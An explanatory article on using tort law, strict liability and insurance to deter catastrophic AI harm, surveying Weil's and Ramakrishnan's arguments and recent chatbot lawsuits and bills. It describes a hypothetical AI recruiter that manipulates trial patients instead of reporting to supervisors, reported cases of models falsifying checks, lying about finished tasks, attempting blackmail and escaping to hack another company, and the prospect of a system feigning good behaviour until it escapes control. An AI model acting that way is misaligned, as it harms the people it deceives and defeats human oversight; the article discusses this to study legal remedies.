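# Tort Liability and Compulsory Insurance for Catastrophic AI Risk

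## How tort law deters harm, and why AI catastrophe is a hard case

Tort law is the part of civil law that lets people sue over wrongs other than broken contracts. Most people encounter it after a car crash, but it also covers punches, surgeons' mistakes and products that injure their buyers. Since 2023, a few economists and legal scholars have proposed using it on companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They hope that companies that expect to pay for the harm their systems do will work harder to avoid a catastrophe, up to and including human extinction. The proposals include making developers pay even when nobody can show carelessness, charging them extra when an accident looks like a narrow escape from something far worse, and requiring them to carry insurance. Most start from American law.

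### What happens in a tort suit

In a tort suit, an injured person (the plaintiff) sues the person or company they hold responsible (the defendant) for money (damages). In August 2025, for example, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenage boy who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in a California court. The estate alleges that the company's chatbot encouraged him, and that OpenAI rushed the chatbot to market over the objections of some of its own safety researchers. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan, lists about a dozen such suits. In one, a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the claim against Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, and the company later agreed to settle.

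Often one company trains a large AI model, another adapts it to a particular task, and a third sells the result. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro, says in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that someone hurt by the system could in principle sue all of them. In most American states, the victim may collect full damages from any one defendant, which can then recover the others' shares from them. Elsewhere, each defendant owes only its own share. Either way, the victim can't collect more than full damages.

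Compensatory damages are meant to cover the plaintiff's loss. In theory, they leave the plaintiff indifferent between being injured and compensated, and not being injured at all. Punitive damages are added to punish the defendant or deter others, and American courts now award them only for malice or recklessness. Their value as a deterrent is clearest when some victims never sue. Suppose a company does $100,000 of harm to each of four people and only one sues. Compensatory damages would cost the company $100,000 for $400,000 of harm, and another $300,000 in punitive damages would make it pay for the full amount.

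### Why having to pay changes what a company does

An externality is a cost that falls on someone outside a transaction. A person deciding whether to walk or drive to work considers the fuel bill and the time saved, but need not consider the risk to a pedestrian he might hit. Similarly, an AI system may harm someone who is neither the developer who sold it nor the customer who bought it, so the price does not include the cost of that harm.

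Liability deters harm by making developers pay for the accidents they cause. Suppose a developer could cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1% by spending $2 million on further testing. The testing is worth doing because it reduces expected harm by $4 million. A developer that will never have to pay for the accident saves $2 million by skipping the tests, but one that expects to pay in full is better off running them, even if no official knows the tests exist.

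When the possible harm is very large, a gamble can be worth taking for a company but not for society. Weil gives the example of a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The gamble is worth about $50 billion to the company. Filan mentions in the same interview that US regulators value a life at around $10 million. At that value, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of $80 billion, not counting future generations. So the company gains on average while the world loses. This calculation leaves out the system's benefits to people who don't pay the company for it, an omission Ramakrishnan emphasizes when he argues against holding developers liable without fault.

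Weil argues that this can work even if juries get some figures wrong, as long as companies expect awards to track the risk on average. A consistent bias would therefore weaken deterrence much more than random errors would. Ramakrishnan quotes the legal scholar Brian Fitzpatrick, who reports that several empirical studies found reputational damage from litigation to be a more effective deterrent than financial losses. The works cited there are about corporate offenders and fraud, so the finding applies only loosely to AI accidents.

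A tax can also make a company bear an external cost, and for pollution it works better than lawsuits. Nobody can trace an injury to one car's exhaust, but every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so a government can charge by the ton. Weil, a former carbon-tax advocate, thinks AI differs in both respects. Harm can be traced to a particular system, so the victim knows whom to sue. Two models of the same size can differ enormously in risk, depending on what their makers did to make them safe, so a tax on size would not track risk.

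Weil does not claim that this holds for every harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, he concedes that nobody could bring a tort suit over AI interference in an election. He also concedes that a victim could not plausibly sue a lab whose only role was to publish work that helped its rivals catch up, which pushed another lab to rush out the system that did the harm.

### Care and activity

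A driver can reduce the risk to pedestrians by keeping to the speed limit and putting his phone away, which economists call taking more care. He can also reduce it by driving less, which lowers his level of activity. Courts treat care and activity level very differently.

Ordinarily the victim must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. If a driver ran someone over in his SUV, Weil writes, the court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed so large a vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to others. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but few if any judges would let a jury hold him liable for it. Under strict liability, he would pay for the accidents he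 caused however careful he was, so he would take the longer route only if the view was worth more to him than the added danger to others.

For an AI developer, care includes testing a model for dangerous abilities and training it to refuse harmful requests. Activity means training or releasing the model at all, rather than waiting. Weil wants a company that sees a one-in-a-million chance of extinction to delay its system, perhaps for six months, until better tools exist for inspecting it. He argues that negligence law cannot address this choice, because when current science can neither predict nor prevent a behaviour, a court cannot name a precaution the company skipped.

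Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about the law. Releasing a model despite a substantial chance that it will behave dangerously can count as a lack of care just as naturally as an excess of activity, and courts already judge such decisions. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also looked for an AI developer that had defended itself by claiming that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to foresee or prevent, and found none. The developers all said that they had taken reasonable precautions.

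The drug cases show that a court can condemn an activity outright when the company knew, or should have known, of a danger so great that nobody should have used the product. But the release that worries Weil would look acceptable by industry standards and carry a small chance of enormous harm. To find that release negligent, a jury would have to decide that a widely shared practice was unreasonable in itself, and Ramakrishnan grants that judges sometimes keep such questions from juries. His argument only partly closes the gap that Weil describes.

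### Where the proposals came from

The economist Robin Hanson made the earliest of them in *Foom Liability*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is slang for an AI system improving itself so quickly that its owners lose control of it. Hanson worries about this less than many people do, and he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the risk was high and impose little burden if it was low. He reasoned that there would be many near misses for every such disaster, and that heavy liability for the near misses would push developers to avoid the disaster too. The post dates from June 2023 or earlier, since a reply, Bayesian Investor's *Foom Liability* (2023), appeared on 29 June. Bayesian Investor's first reaction was that the scheme amounted to a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known believer in foom, said he could see the scheme helping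 if governments enforced it worldwide.

Weil's law review paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), is dated January 13, 2024. A summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, appeared on the web forum LessWrong a month later. Ramakrishnan cites the paper under a newer title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, as forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review in 2027. Cristian Trout wrote two papers in 2024. In one, he argued that developers should be strictly and exclusively liable for harm, largely because they can avoid it at the lowest cost. In the other, from September, Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory government insurance programme in which developers of models above a certain computing threshold would pay a fee for each training run, based on its risk.

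### Paying victims and preventing harm

These authors disagree, sometimes without saying so, about the purpose of tort law. It compensates victims and deters harm, and the same rule usually does both. According to *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* in the ALI Adviser, the mainstream theory is that a business that bears the full cost of injuries will adopt reasonably safe practices, and its liability insurance will pay the people it still injures.

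In a catastrophe, compensation and deterrence call for different rules. If the main goal is compensation, what matters is a large fund that pays out quickly, regardless of who finances it. If it is deterrence, the company that took the risk has to pay, even if the money goes to someone other than the victims. Weil firmly favors deterrence. He thinks a liability cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what the American nuclear industry can owe for an accident while making it easier for victims to recover, makes sense only for people who put compensation first. He would also divert part of any punitive damages into a fund for AI safety. Similarly, Hanson added a note to his own post in June 2024 asking that the bulk of the extra damages go to "a much more diffuse recipient" than the victims.

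Many tort scholars would object that both purposes miss the point of tort law, which is justice between wrongdoer and victim. Ramakrishnan believes such ideas are central to tort doctrine, but he mostly sets them aside here, arguing that preventing something like a biological catastrophe plausibly matters far more than what two litigants owe each other.

### Acting after harm and acting before it

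A tort suit begins after somebody gets hurt, whereas a regulator can step in earlier by telling companies which tests to run or which systems not to build. A regulator can also penalise a company that disobeys, even if no harm follows. Weil favours relying on tort mainly because officials lack the knowledge to write good rules. They would need to know how big the risks are and what to do about them, and even the leading labs do not know how to make their most powerful systems safe. Liability leaves the question of what to do to the people with the most expertise and puts their money at stake. It also lets a court examine a failure that actually happened. Weil accepts safety rules as long as the statute includes a "savings clause", a provision that the rules do not displace tort suits.

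In 2024 Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that tort should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil's reply, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), gave tort the main role. Ramakrishnan has since raised a harder objection. The prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason not to look for dangers in their own systems, or not to tell anyone what they find, and society currently depends on them to find those dangers. Legislatures could add extra damages for failing to investigate, but he doubts that this would be enough and wants independent parties with the legal power to check developers' work before anything goes wrong. Weil's argument from ignorance does not meet this objection, because the company that knows most about a system is also best able to keep quiet about it.

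### The clinical trial

An example in Weil's Noema essay illustrates the appeal and limits of a tort suit. A drug company puts an AI system in charge of a clinical trial. The drug has a real chance of severe side effects, and honest recruiting brings in too few volunteers. Instead of telling its supervisors about the shortfall, the system manipulates patients into taking part. The drug badly injures some of them, and they sue.

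Probably neither the drug company nor the developer wanted any of this. The system was misaligned, in the sense that it used methods its makers and users did not intend. Weil calls the case a near miss because the system revealed its misalignment by causing a harm small enough for a court to deal with, and its owners would now reprogram it or shut it down. A system that better understood its situation might have behaved as intended until it had a chance to escape human control.

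The patients could still lose, even with an injury, a defendant and a working court. They have to prove fault, and if the developer ran all the industry-standard tests, they may struggle to identify a precaution that would have prevented the deception.

Suppose instead that the same flaw killed a million people. At $10 million a life, the damages would come to $10 trillion, which no AI developer could pay. Once a company faces bankruptcy, it has no further financial reason to keep the accident from growing.

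Finally, if the system caused human extinction, or a collapse so complete that the courts stopped working, nobody could sue. In an extinction, the company's owners would die too, as Weil points out, and that gives them some reason to be careful, though far less than the deaths of eight billion people would justify.

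## Carelessness and defective products: what a victim must prove now

A person who sues an AI developer in an American court today will usually argue that the company was negligent, that it sold a defective product, or both. According to Ramakrishnan, only negligence clearly applies, because courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product.

### The elements of negligence

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must establish that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused her injury, and that the injury is one for which courts award damages. As Weil explained to Filan, duty is a question of law for the judge, while the jury decides whether the defendant breached it. A judge who finds no duty can therefore end the case before a jury hears it.

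Duty is rarely in doubt when a company's own conduct creates a risk of physical injury, and it can extend to harm done by a thief. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court held that whoever keeps anthrax must guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law would also cover a lab that lets an insider steal a dangerous model. Courts demand less of people who sell everyday goods. A car dealer, for example, has no duty to check whether a customer has a driving licence. Nobody knows yet whether courts will treat general-purpose models more like anthrax or more like cars, and Ramakrishnan leaves open how far a developer's duty should extend when a criminal misuses a model the developer released to the public.

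The duty of care is narrower when the victim loses only money or peace of mind. If a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer has no negligence claim against the company under existing doctrine. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that malfunctions and repeatedly enters someone's online database. It destroys nothing, but the owner has to spend heavily to understand the threat and cannot recover the money in tort. This gap also matters for catastrophic risk, because an AI system that breaks into computers without instructions looks like a near miss. Weil and Hanson want courts to charge developers extra for such events, but here nobody could sue.

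Ramakrishnan proposes that courts fill the gap by recognising a duty to take care not to release AI agents whose acts would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person did them. He finds some support in a 2023 decision by New York's highest court that let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for negligently supervising the employee responsible, even though the loss was purely financial.

### Naming the precaution

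Weil thinks people who sue over AI injuries will probably fail to prove breach. The plaintiff has to identify something reasonable the developer could have done that would have prevented the injury, and under current law, not building or not releasing the model does not count. Suppose a developer runs every safety test its competitors run, the model passes, and a few months after release it does something dangerous that nobody had seen a model do before. The plaintiff can argue that the developer should have tested more, but would have to say which test and why a reasonable company would have thought to run it.

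Weil has written that other legal scholars dispute his account of current law only at the margins, but Ramakrishnan's disagreement is larger. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a model can itself be careless, and that plaintiffs don't need to explain why a model did what it did. When an employee injures somebody and the victim sues the company over bad hiring or supervision, the court looks at things like accident rates and the quality of training, and nobody has to explain how the employee's brain works. A jury can assess a developer's testing and monitoring in the same way.

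Ramakrishnan also thinks a model's behaviour can itself be evidence of negligence. Under a doctrine called res ipsa loquitur, courts already let juries infer negligence from types of accident that ordinarily result from carelessness. Ramakrishnan proposes a version for AI. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or deliberate wrong if a human did it, or that clearly violates people's expectations of safety, the plaintiff could reach the jury without any further evidence of breach. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful. Either would help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert witness. He expects some to have this problem because many of the people who understand frontier models used to work for the labs, may still hold shares in them, or need their permission to study the models.

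This proposal assumes that a shocking malfunction usually means the developer either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the danger or knew of the danger and went ahead. That is quite believable for a chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself, because developers know about the problem and have tools against it. It is much less believable for the system Weil has in mind, whose makers used the best available methods and still could not predict what it would do.

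Ramakrishnan cites others who prefer negligence. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin think it flexible enough to meet new challenges, and Bryan Choi and Chinmayi Sharma would hold AI developers to a professional standard of care, as malpractice law does for doctors. In 2024, Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey wrote RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a guide to existing law for developers, policymakers and others without legal training who want to know what a developer might owe after a large-scale harm and how to reduce that exposure. Ramakrishnan and Mark Geistfeld of New York University are also the reporters, or lead drafters, of an American Law Institute project that The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes. Judges often rely on the institute's summaries of the law, so the project may influence courts.

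### Showing that the precaution would have helped

A plaintiff who proves that a company was careless must also show that the carelessness caused her injury. If a developer skipped some tests and its model then gave advice that hurt someone, the victim must show that the tests would have prevented the injury, perhaps because the developer would have seen the problem and held the model back. Weil argues that this may be difficult because nobody can trace the advice through the model's internal workings.

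Ramakrishnan answers that courts have often relaxed the rule when it would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, for example, the victim can seldom prove that she would have read and obeyed the warning, so many courts presume that she would have. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. A search might well have been useless, but the court of appeals made the company pay full damages.

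These cases do show that Weil overstates the difficulty of causation. They help much less with breach, because judges tend to be generous about causation once the plaintiff has strong evidence that the defendant behaved badly. Everyone knew what the captain should have done, but a victim who cannot say what the developer should have done gets little from that generosity.

In Weil's clinical trial example, an AI system manipulated patients into taking a drug that injured them. Because their injuries are physical, the patients have no difficulty establishing a duty of care. They have a fairly ordinary negligence case against the drug company, which let the system recruit volunteers and apparently did not check what it told them. Reading a sample of the messages is a precaution that jurors can easily understand, and it would probably have exposed the manipulation.

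The patients' case against the developer is harder. If the developer's staff saw the model deceive people during testing and released it anyway, the patients could use that as evidence of carelessness. If the developer ran the usual tests and saw no deception, the patients need an expert to name a further test and testify that it would have caught a model that turned manipulative only when honest recruiting fell short. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, they could do without the expert, because a human recruiter who deceived patients in this way would have committed a serious wrong. The developer could still use its test records to argue that it acted as any reasonable company would, and the jury might agree.

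### Manufacture, design and warning

Product liability grew partly out of a similar frustration. In 1944, in a suit against a Coca-Cola bottler, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that an injured person usually cannot identify the cause of a defect because she does not know the manufacturing process as the manufacturer does. Someone injured by a language model is in much the same position. The plaintiff in a product case must prove a defect, and American law recognizes three kinds.

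A manufacturing defect is a flaw in how particular units were made, such as a contaminated batch or a badly assembled brake. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care. Misbehaving AI models seldom fit this category. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves, so a tendency to manipulate people would be present in every copy. A copy corrupted on its way to a customer might qualify.

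A design defect is a danger present in a whole product line, and courts use two tests for it. The risk-utility test weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits, and in many states the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design was available. For example, a chatbot that refused every question about drug doses would prevent some overdoses, but nurses could not use it to check doses, and a jury would have to decide whether the added safety was worth that loss. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design was a substantial factor in her injury, the company must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The consumer-expectations test, which some states use for at least some products, asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

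A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger that the seller knew of or should have known of.

### What counts as the design of a trained model?

Developers find a model's weights through an automated search that uses enormous quantities of text, rather than designing them directly. Some of their later choices do look like design. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) instructing a chatbot to place great importance on pleasing the user, which could encourage it to agree with a psychotic person's delusions. The plaintiff can point to that instruction and propose a different one.

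A plaintiff will find it much harder to propose an alternative design when a model has a hidden tendency that nothing in its instructions would lead anyone to expect. The complaint is then that the developer should have tested the model more before releasing it, and Ramakrishnan thinks that asking jurors about "an alternative design" would only confuse them. Some of the most important failures are in the company's conduct rather than in the model. Employees might fail to notice that a customer is using the model to plan an attack, or the company might give a capable but unsafeguarded version to someone it should not have trusted. In both cases the model works as intended, so the plaintiff cannot point to a defective design.

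If researchers do not know how to remove a behaviour, the developer can also argue that no safer design existed. New Jersey's product liability statute makes this a defence to design claims unless the plaintiff can show that a practical and technically feasible alternative was available. So a plaintiff whose negligence claim fails because she cannot name a precaution may do no better with a design claim in a risk-utility state, where she has to name a safer design.

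The consumer expectations test suits unexplained behaviour much better. A parent does not need to know anything about neural networks to say that a chatbot should not encourage a child to commit suicide. Ramakrishnan notes that courts applying this test could often reach the same result by inferring negligence from the accident, but the test does help the plaintiff because the developer's care is no defence. The test is harder to use for victims who were not using the product. He cites a 1998 federal appeals decision that rejected a claim against a fertilizer company by someone injured after a third party turned its fertilizer into a weapon. The plaintiff could not show that the fertilizer was less safe than a farmer would expect. Likewise, a biologist who asks a model for help with a virus might be entirely satisfied with it even if it would also help somebody start a pandemic.

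Warnings have the same weakness, since they mostly reach customers. The company also has to know what to warn about. A developer that has seen its model deceive testers can say so, but one that has seen no problems can say little more than that the model may behave unpredictably. A warning that general would not prompt a drug company to check its recruiting messages for manipulation.

In the clinical trial, the patients would first have to persuade the court that the system was a product and that the developer had sold it to the drug company. If the drug company had trained the system itself for internal use, there would have been no sale and product liability would not apply. Even if there was a sale, the patients would find it hard to describe a reasonable alternative design. They could propose instructions forbidding the system to mislead volunteers, but they would need evidence that it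 would have followed them. Human review of the messages would have worked better, but it is a way of using the product and arguably not part of its design.

The consumer-expectations test looks more promising for the patients. The consumer here was the drug company, which surely expected a recruiter that did not manipulate people, so its expectations happened to match the patients' interests. If the drug company had been happy to get its volunteers by any means, the patients would be in the same position as the person injured by the fertilizer weapon. In California, they might do better under the risk-utility test, because the developer would have to prove that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks.

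### Is software a product?

Software companies have mostly avoided this kind of liability, although no general statute protects them. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that tort law applies unless another law makes an exception. The best-known American exception, Section 230, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them and does not mention software in general.

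Courts have begun to treat some software as a product, though not consistently. Ramakrishnan cites a 2025 Missouri appeals court ruling that the ride-hailing app Lyft is a product. In 2023 a federal court in California held that certain design features of social media platforms are products. A California state court held the same year that the platforms were not products, but it let negligence claims against them proceed. Neither 2023 ruling binds the California trial court now handling most of the suits against OpenAI.

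Even if models count as products, product liability would leave large gaps, because it covers only things that a company sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan points out that it would not cover injuries caused by a model that an insider steals, that a foreign power intercepts on its way to a government laboratory for testing, or that the company uses only internally. He thinks that internal use may carry some of the most serious risks, and he reports that one internally deployed model has already escaped and hacked into another company. Victims in all these cases would have to sue in negligence.

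### The chatbot cases

The first major ruling came in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A federal trial judge in Florida rejected the company's argument that its companion chatbot was a service and not a product, and declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling let the product claims proceed, but at that preliminary stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. The ruling applied Florida law, as Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026) points out, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. A settlement in January 2026 ended the case before anyone had to prove a defect.

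The largest group of cases is against OpenAI. The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In February 2026 a California judge brought twelve of these suits together. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lets one court manage them but does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or was defective. The motion that led to the order discussed eight of the suits. Five were over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. Four of the eight plead negligence per se, a rule under which breaking a safety statute can itself establish a breach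 of duty. The coordinated cases were still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500.

Most of these plaintiffs are users or their families, but some suits concern people who never used the chatbot. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose". His estate has sued separately, alleging that ChatGPT supported his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI tried to end that second suit and failed, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. That does not mean any court has found ChatGPT responsible for the deaths.

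In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. Within a week or so, a San Francisco judge issued an interim order to protect her, requiring the company to keep the account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The complaint in what appears to be the same case, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means handing something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. Negligent entrustment does not require a defective product, and it arguably describes her situation better than the design claim does.

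The case against xAI raises the same difficulty more sharply. The plaintiff in *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* alleges that the company's chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at users' request. She sued the company, not the users. Her claims, listed by Stone (2026) in *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*, include all three kinds of product defect, negligence, public nuisance and violation of her privacy. If her allegations are true, the users got the images they asked for, so the product would not be defective under a test based only on their expectations. The court had not yet addressed these claims when Stone wrote in February.

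### Bills and laws that treat AI as a product

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Its definition covers both chatbots and AI components inside other products. A developer could face claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability. A plaintiff alleging defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. She could also rely on circumstantial evidence if the harm was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, much as under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule. Individuals, groups of victims and attorneys general could sue in federal court, which would suit a harm with thousands of victims. The right to sue does not appear to depend on having used the product. The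 bill would also apply to injuries that happened before it became law, a provision that may face constitutional objections.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft she released in March 2026, goes further on design. A plaintiff would not need to offer an alternative design if the existing one was "manifestly unreasonable". Stone (2026), in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*, reports that developers could also face negligence and warranty claims for physical, financial, reputational and psychological harm, among others. That would close the gap for victims who lose only money, and the list does not seem to exclude strangers. The provision closest to catastrophic risk is outside the liability rules. Developers of advanced AI could be fined at least $1 million a day for failing to take part in mandatory federal evaluations. Blackburn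 had not formally introduced the draft when Stone wrote later that month.

New Jersey Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026, is the most generous to the plaintiffs it covers. It would make a chatbot provider liable for any injury to a user from using the chatbot, even if the provider had taken all reasonable care. Legal 500 notes that the bill does not specify whether the user would still have to prove a defect, or whether a provider could defend itself by showing that no safer design was feasible. But the bill covers only users. If it had been in force where the Soelbergs lived, the son's estate might have benefited, but his mother's would have had to rely on existing law. The patients in the clinical trial might count as users if they had exchanged messages with the recruiter. If a chatbot helped someone release a pathogen, it could injure millions of people who had never used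 it, and the bill would give them no new rights. By November it had passed one committee but neither house of the legislature.

California has already passed a less ambitious law, which bars defendants from arguing that they are not responsible because the AI acted autonomously. The plaintiff must still prove negligence or a defect. None of these measures addresses damages larger than the company can pay.

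### The European directive

The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 1985 defined a defective product as one that does not provide "the safety which a person is entitled to expect". Ramakrishnan notes that this wording arguably covers everyone's legitimate expectations, not only those of consumers, which would help a person hurt by someone else's fertilizer. A revised directive, adopted in 2024, is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly includes software, AI systems among them, but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Any natural person, whether or not she used the product, can claim for covered harms, which include death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury and damage to property. The directive also removes countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for a series of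 identical defective items, which could matter if one model injured many people.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses harm from behaviour that nobody can explain. A court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make causation easier to prove in fault-based claims, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. European victims who cannot use the product rules, such as those harmed by a model that a company never put on the market, will therefore depend on national fault law.

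The revised directive also keeps a defence for developers who prove that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although individual countries may remove it. The developer of an unpredictable system could therefore still win in Europe, but it would bear the burden of proof. In an American negligence suit, the victim has to prove that a reasonable company would have prevented the danger.

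## Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under American tort law, some defendants must pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. This strict liability applies to someone whose pet tiger bites off a neighbour's hand or whose dynamite blast hits a passer-by with rubble. Weil wants the law to treat building the most advanced AI systems the same way.

### What makes an activity abnormally dangerous

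Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, part of the American Law Institute's summary of the law, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage.

Blasting is subject to strict liability because few people do it and it remains dangerous even when done carefully. A skilled crew that clears the area and measures its charges can still throw rock farther than it expected. Wild animals fall under a separate rule for much the same reasons, since a tiger remains dangerous behind a good fence and hardly anyone keeps one. Driving kills far more people than blasting does, and some of the danger remains however carefully people drive, but victims have to prove negligence because almost everybody drives.

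The rule mainly protects bystanders. Indiana has applied strict liability for well over a century to blasting that harms neighbours and other bystanders, as Molter (2024) wrote for the state's supreme court. The model jury instruction in Illinois Courts' *Ultrahazardous Activities* holds the defendant liable "regardless of the amount of care used", except to people who knew the danger and chose to take part. Bystanders, who fare poorly when a court asks what consumers expected of a product, would therefore fare comparatively well under this rule.

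Plaintiffs would still have to prove causation under strict liability. Maine's highest court adopted the rule in 2009, in a blasting case reprinted by Open Casebook, but it sent the case back because the homeowners and the blasting company still disagreed about whether the explosions had damaged the property.

Courts may cite either version of the test, and some have kept the older one, from the *Restatement (Second)*, where the newer one is controversial, according to CALI's *Introduction to Strict Liability*. The older test lists six factors, and common usage is only one of them, so widespread use of AI would be less of an obstacle for a plaintiff. However, judges applying it have often refused strict liability because they thought reasonable care would remove the danger. Under either version the judge decides whether an activity qualifies, as Weil explained to Filan, so a plaintiff could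 lose on strict liability before a jury heard anything about AI risk.

### Weil's four premises

Weil claims that nobody yet knows how to make the most advanced AI systems reliably safe, and that negligence courts do not ask whether an activity, such as driving an SUV, was worth undertaking. He infers that only strict liability will make a developer consider whether to train or release a system at all. He argues that this would not stop worthwhile progress, because a developer whose system did more good than harm could pay for the harm and still make a profit.

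Suppose a developer would earn $50 million by releasing a model now, with an expected $80 million of harm to strangers. If it waited six months for better safety tools, it would earn $30 million and the expected harm would fall to $10 million. A developer that has run all the standard tests and expects to win any negligence suit will release now. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $30 million by releasing now and make $20 million by waiting, so it would wait.

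One developer's own description of AI safety supports the first premise. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote to California lawmakers about SB 1047, a proposed safety bill, and described AI safety as a young field whose best practices were still a matter for original research. Anthropic wanted a developer to share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the disaster. Weil replied that if best practice is still a research question, a company could follow it faithfully and still release something that helps an attacker shut down a city's power grid.

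Ramakrishnan cites similar, more recent evidence from a 2026 report by METR, which evaluates frontier models. In it, developers reported models that got around constraints, falsified checks and lied to users about finishing tasks. He also notes that researchers dispute how much to infer from the more dramatic experiments, such as those in which models attempted blackmail.

These admissions establish only that current methods are imperfect. Section 20 also requires the plaintiff to show that the remaining risk of physical harm is highly significant. Weil can point out that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That would make it awkward for their lawyers to call the danger unforeseeable, but a judge could find it foreseeable and still too remote or speculative to count.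 The argument also covers only the most capable systems, so it gives no reason to apply strict liability to every chatbot.

The second premise seems to overstate the law, since courts in the drug cases condemned the decision to sell at all. Ramakrishnan adds an English example, *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Californian courts ask jurors only whether a careful person would have done what the defendant did, without separating care from activity as economists do. A developer that told jurors it had been unable to reduce the risk of egregious behaviour, and had released the model anyway, would invite punitive damages. But judges can keep such claims from juries, particularly when the complaint is that a company made a product at all. Strict liability would at least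 settle in advance that an expected harm counts against a release, including when the whole industry was taking the same risk.

### Is anyone else keeping a tiger?

Whether AI counts as uncommon depends on how a court describes the activity. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and Weil's argument is about those companies.

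The *Restatement* complicates his argument. Its commentary treats supplying electricity as a common activity, even though only one company in a town may do it, because the wires reach nearly every home. A developer whose model is on most people's phones would surely use that comparison. The comparison would be weaker for a model that the company used only internally or released to a few customers.

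Ramakrishnan raises a different objection: as more developers build models with dangerous abilities, it becomes harder to call building them uncommon. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that within a year and a half Chinese companies would publish models as good at hacking as Anthropic's newest. The objection is strong against a rule that names a fixed ability, such as designing new pathogens, but weaker against a rule for models more capable than any yet released, since there will never be many of those at once. The second kind of rule also better fits Weil's worry about behaviour that nobody has seen before.

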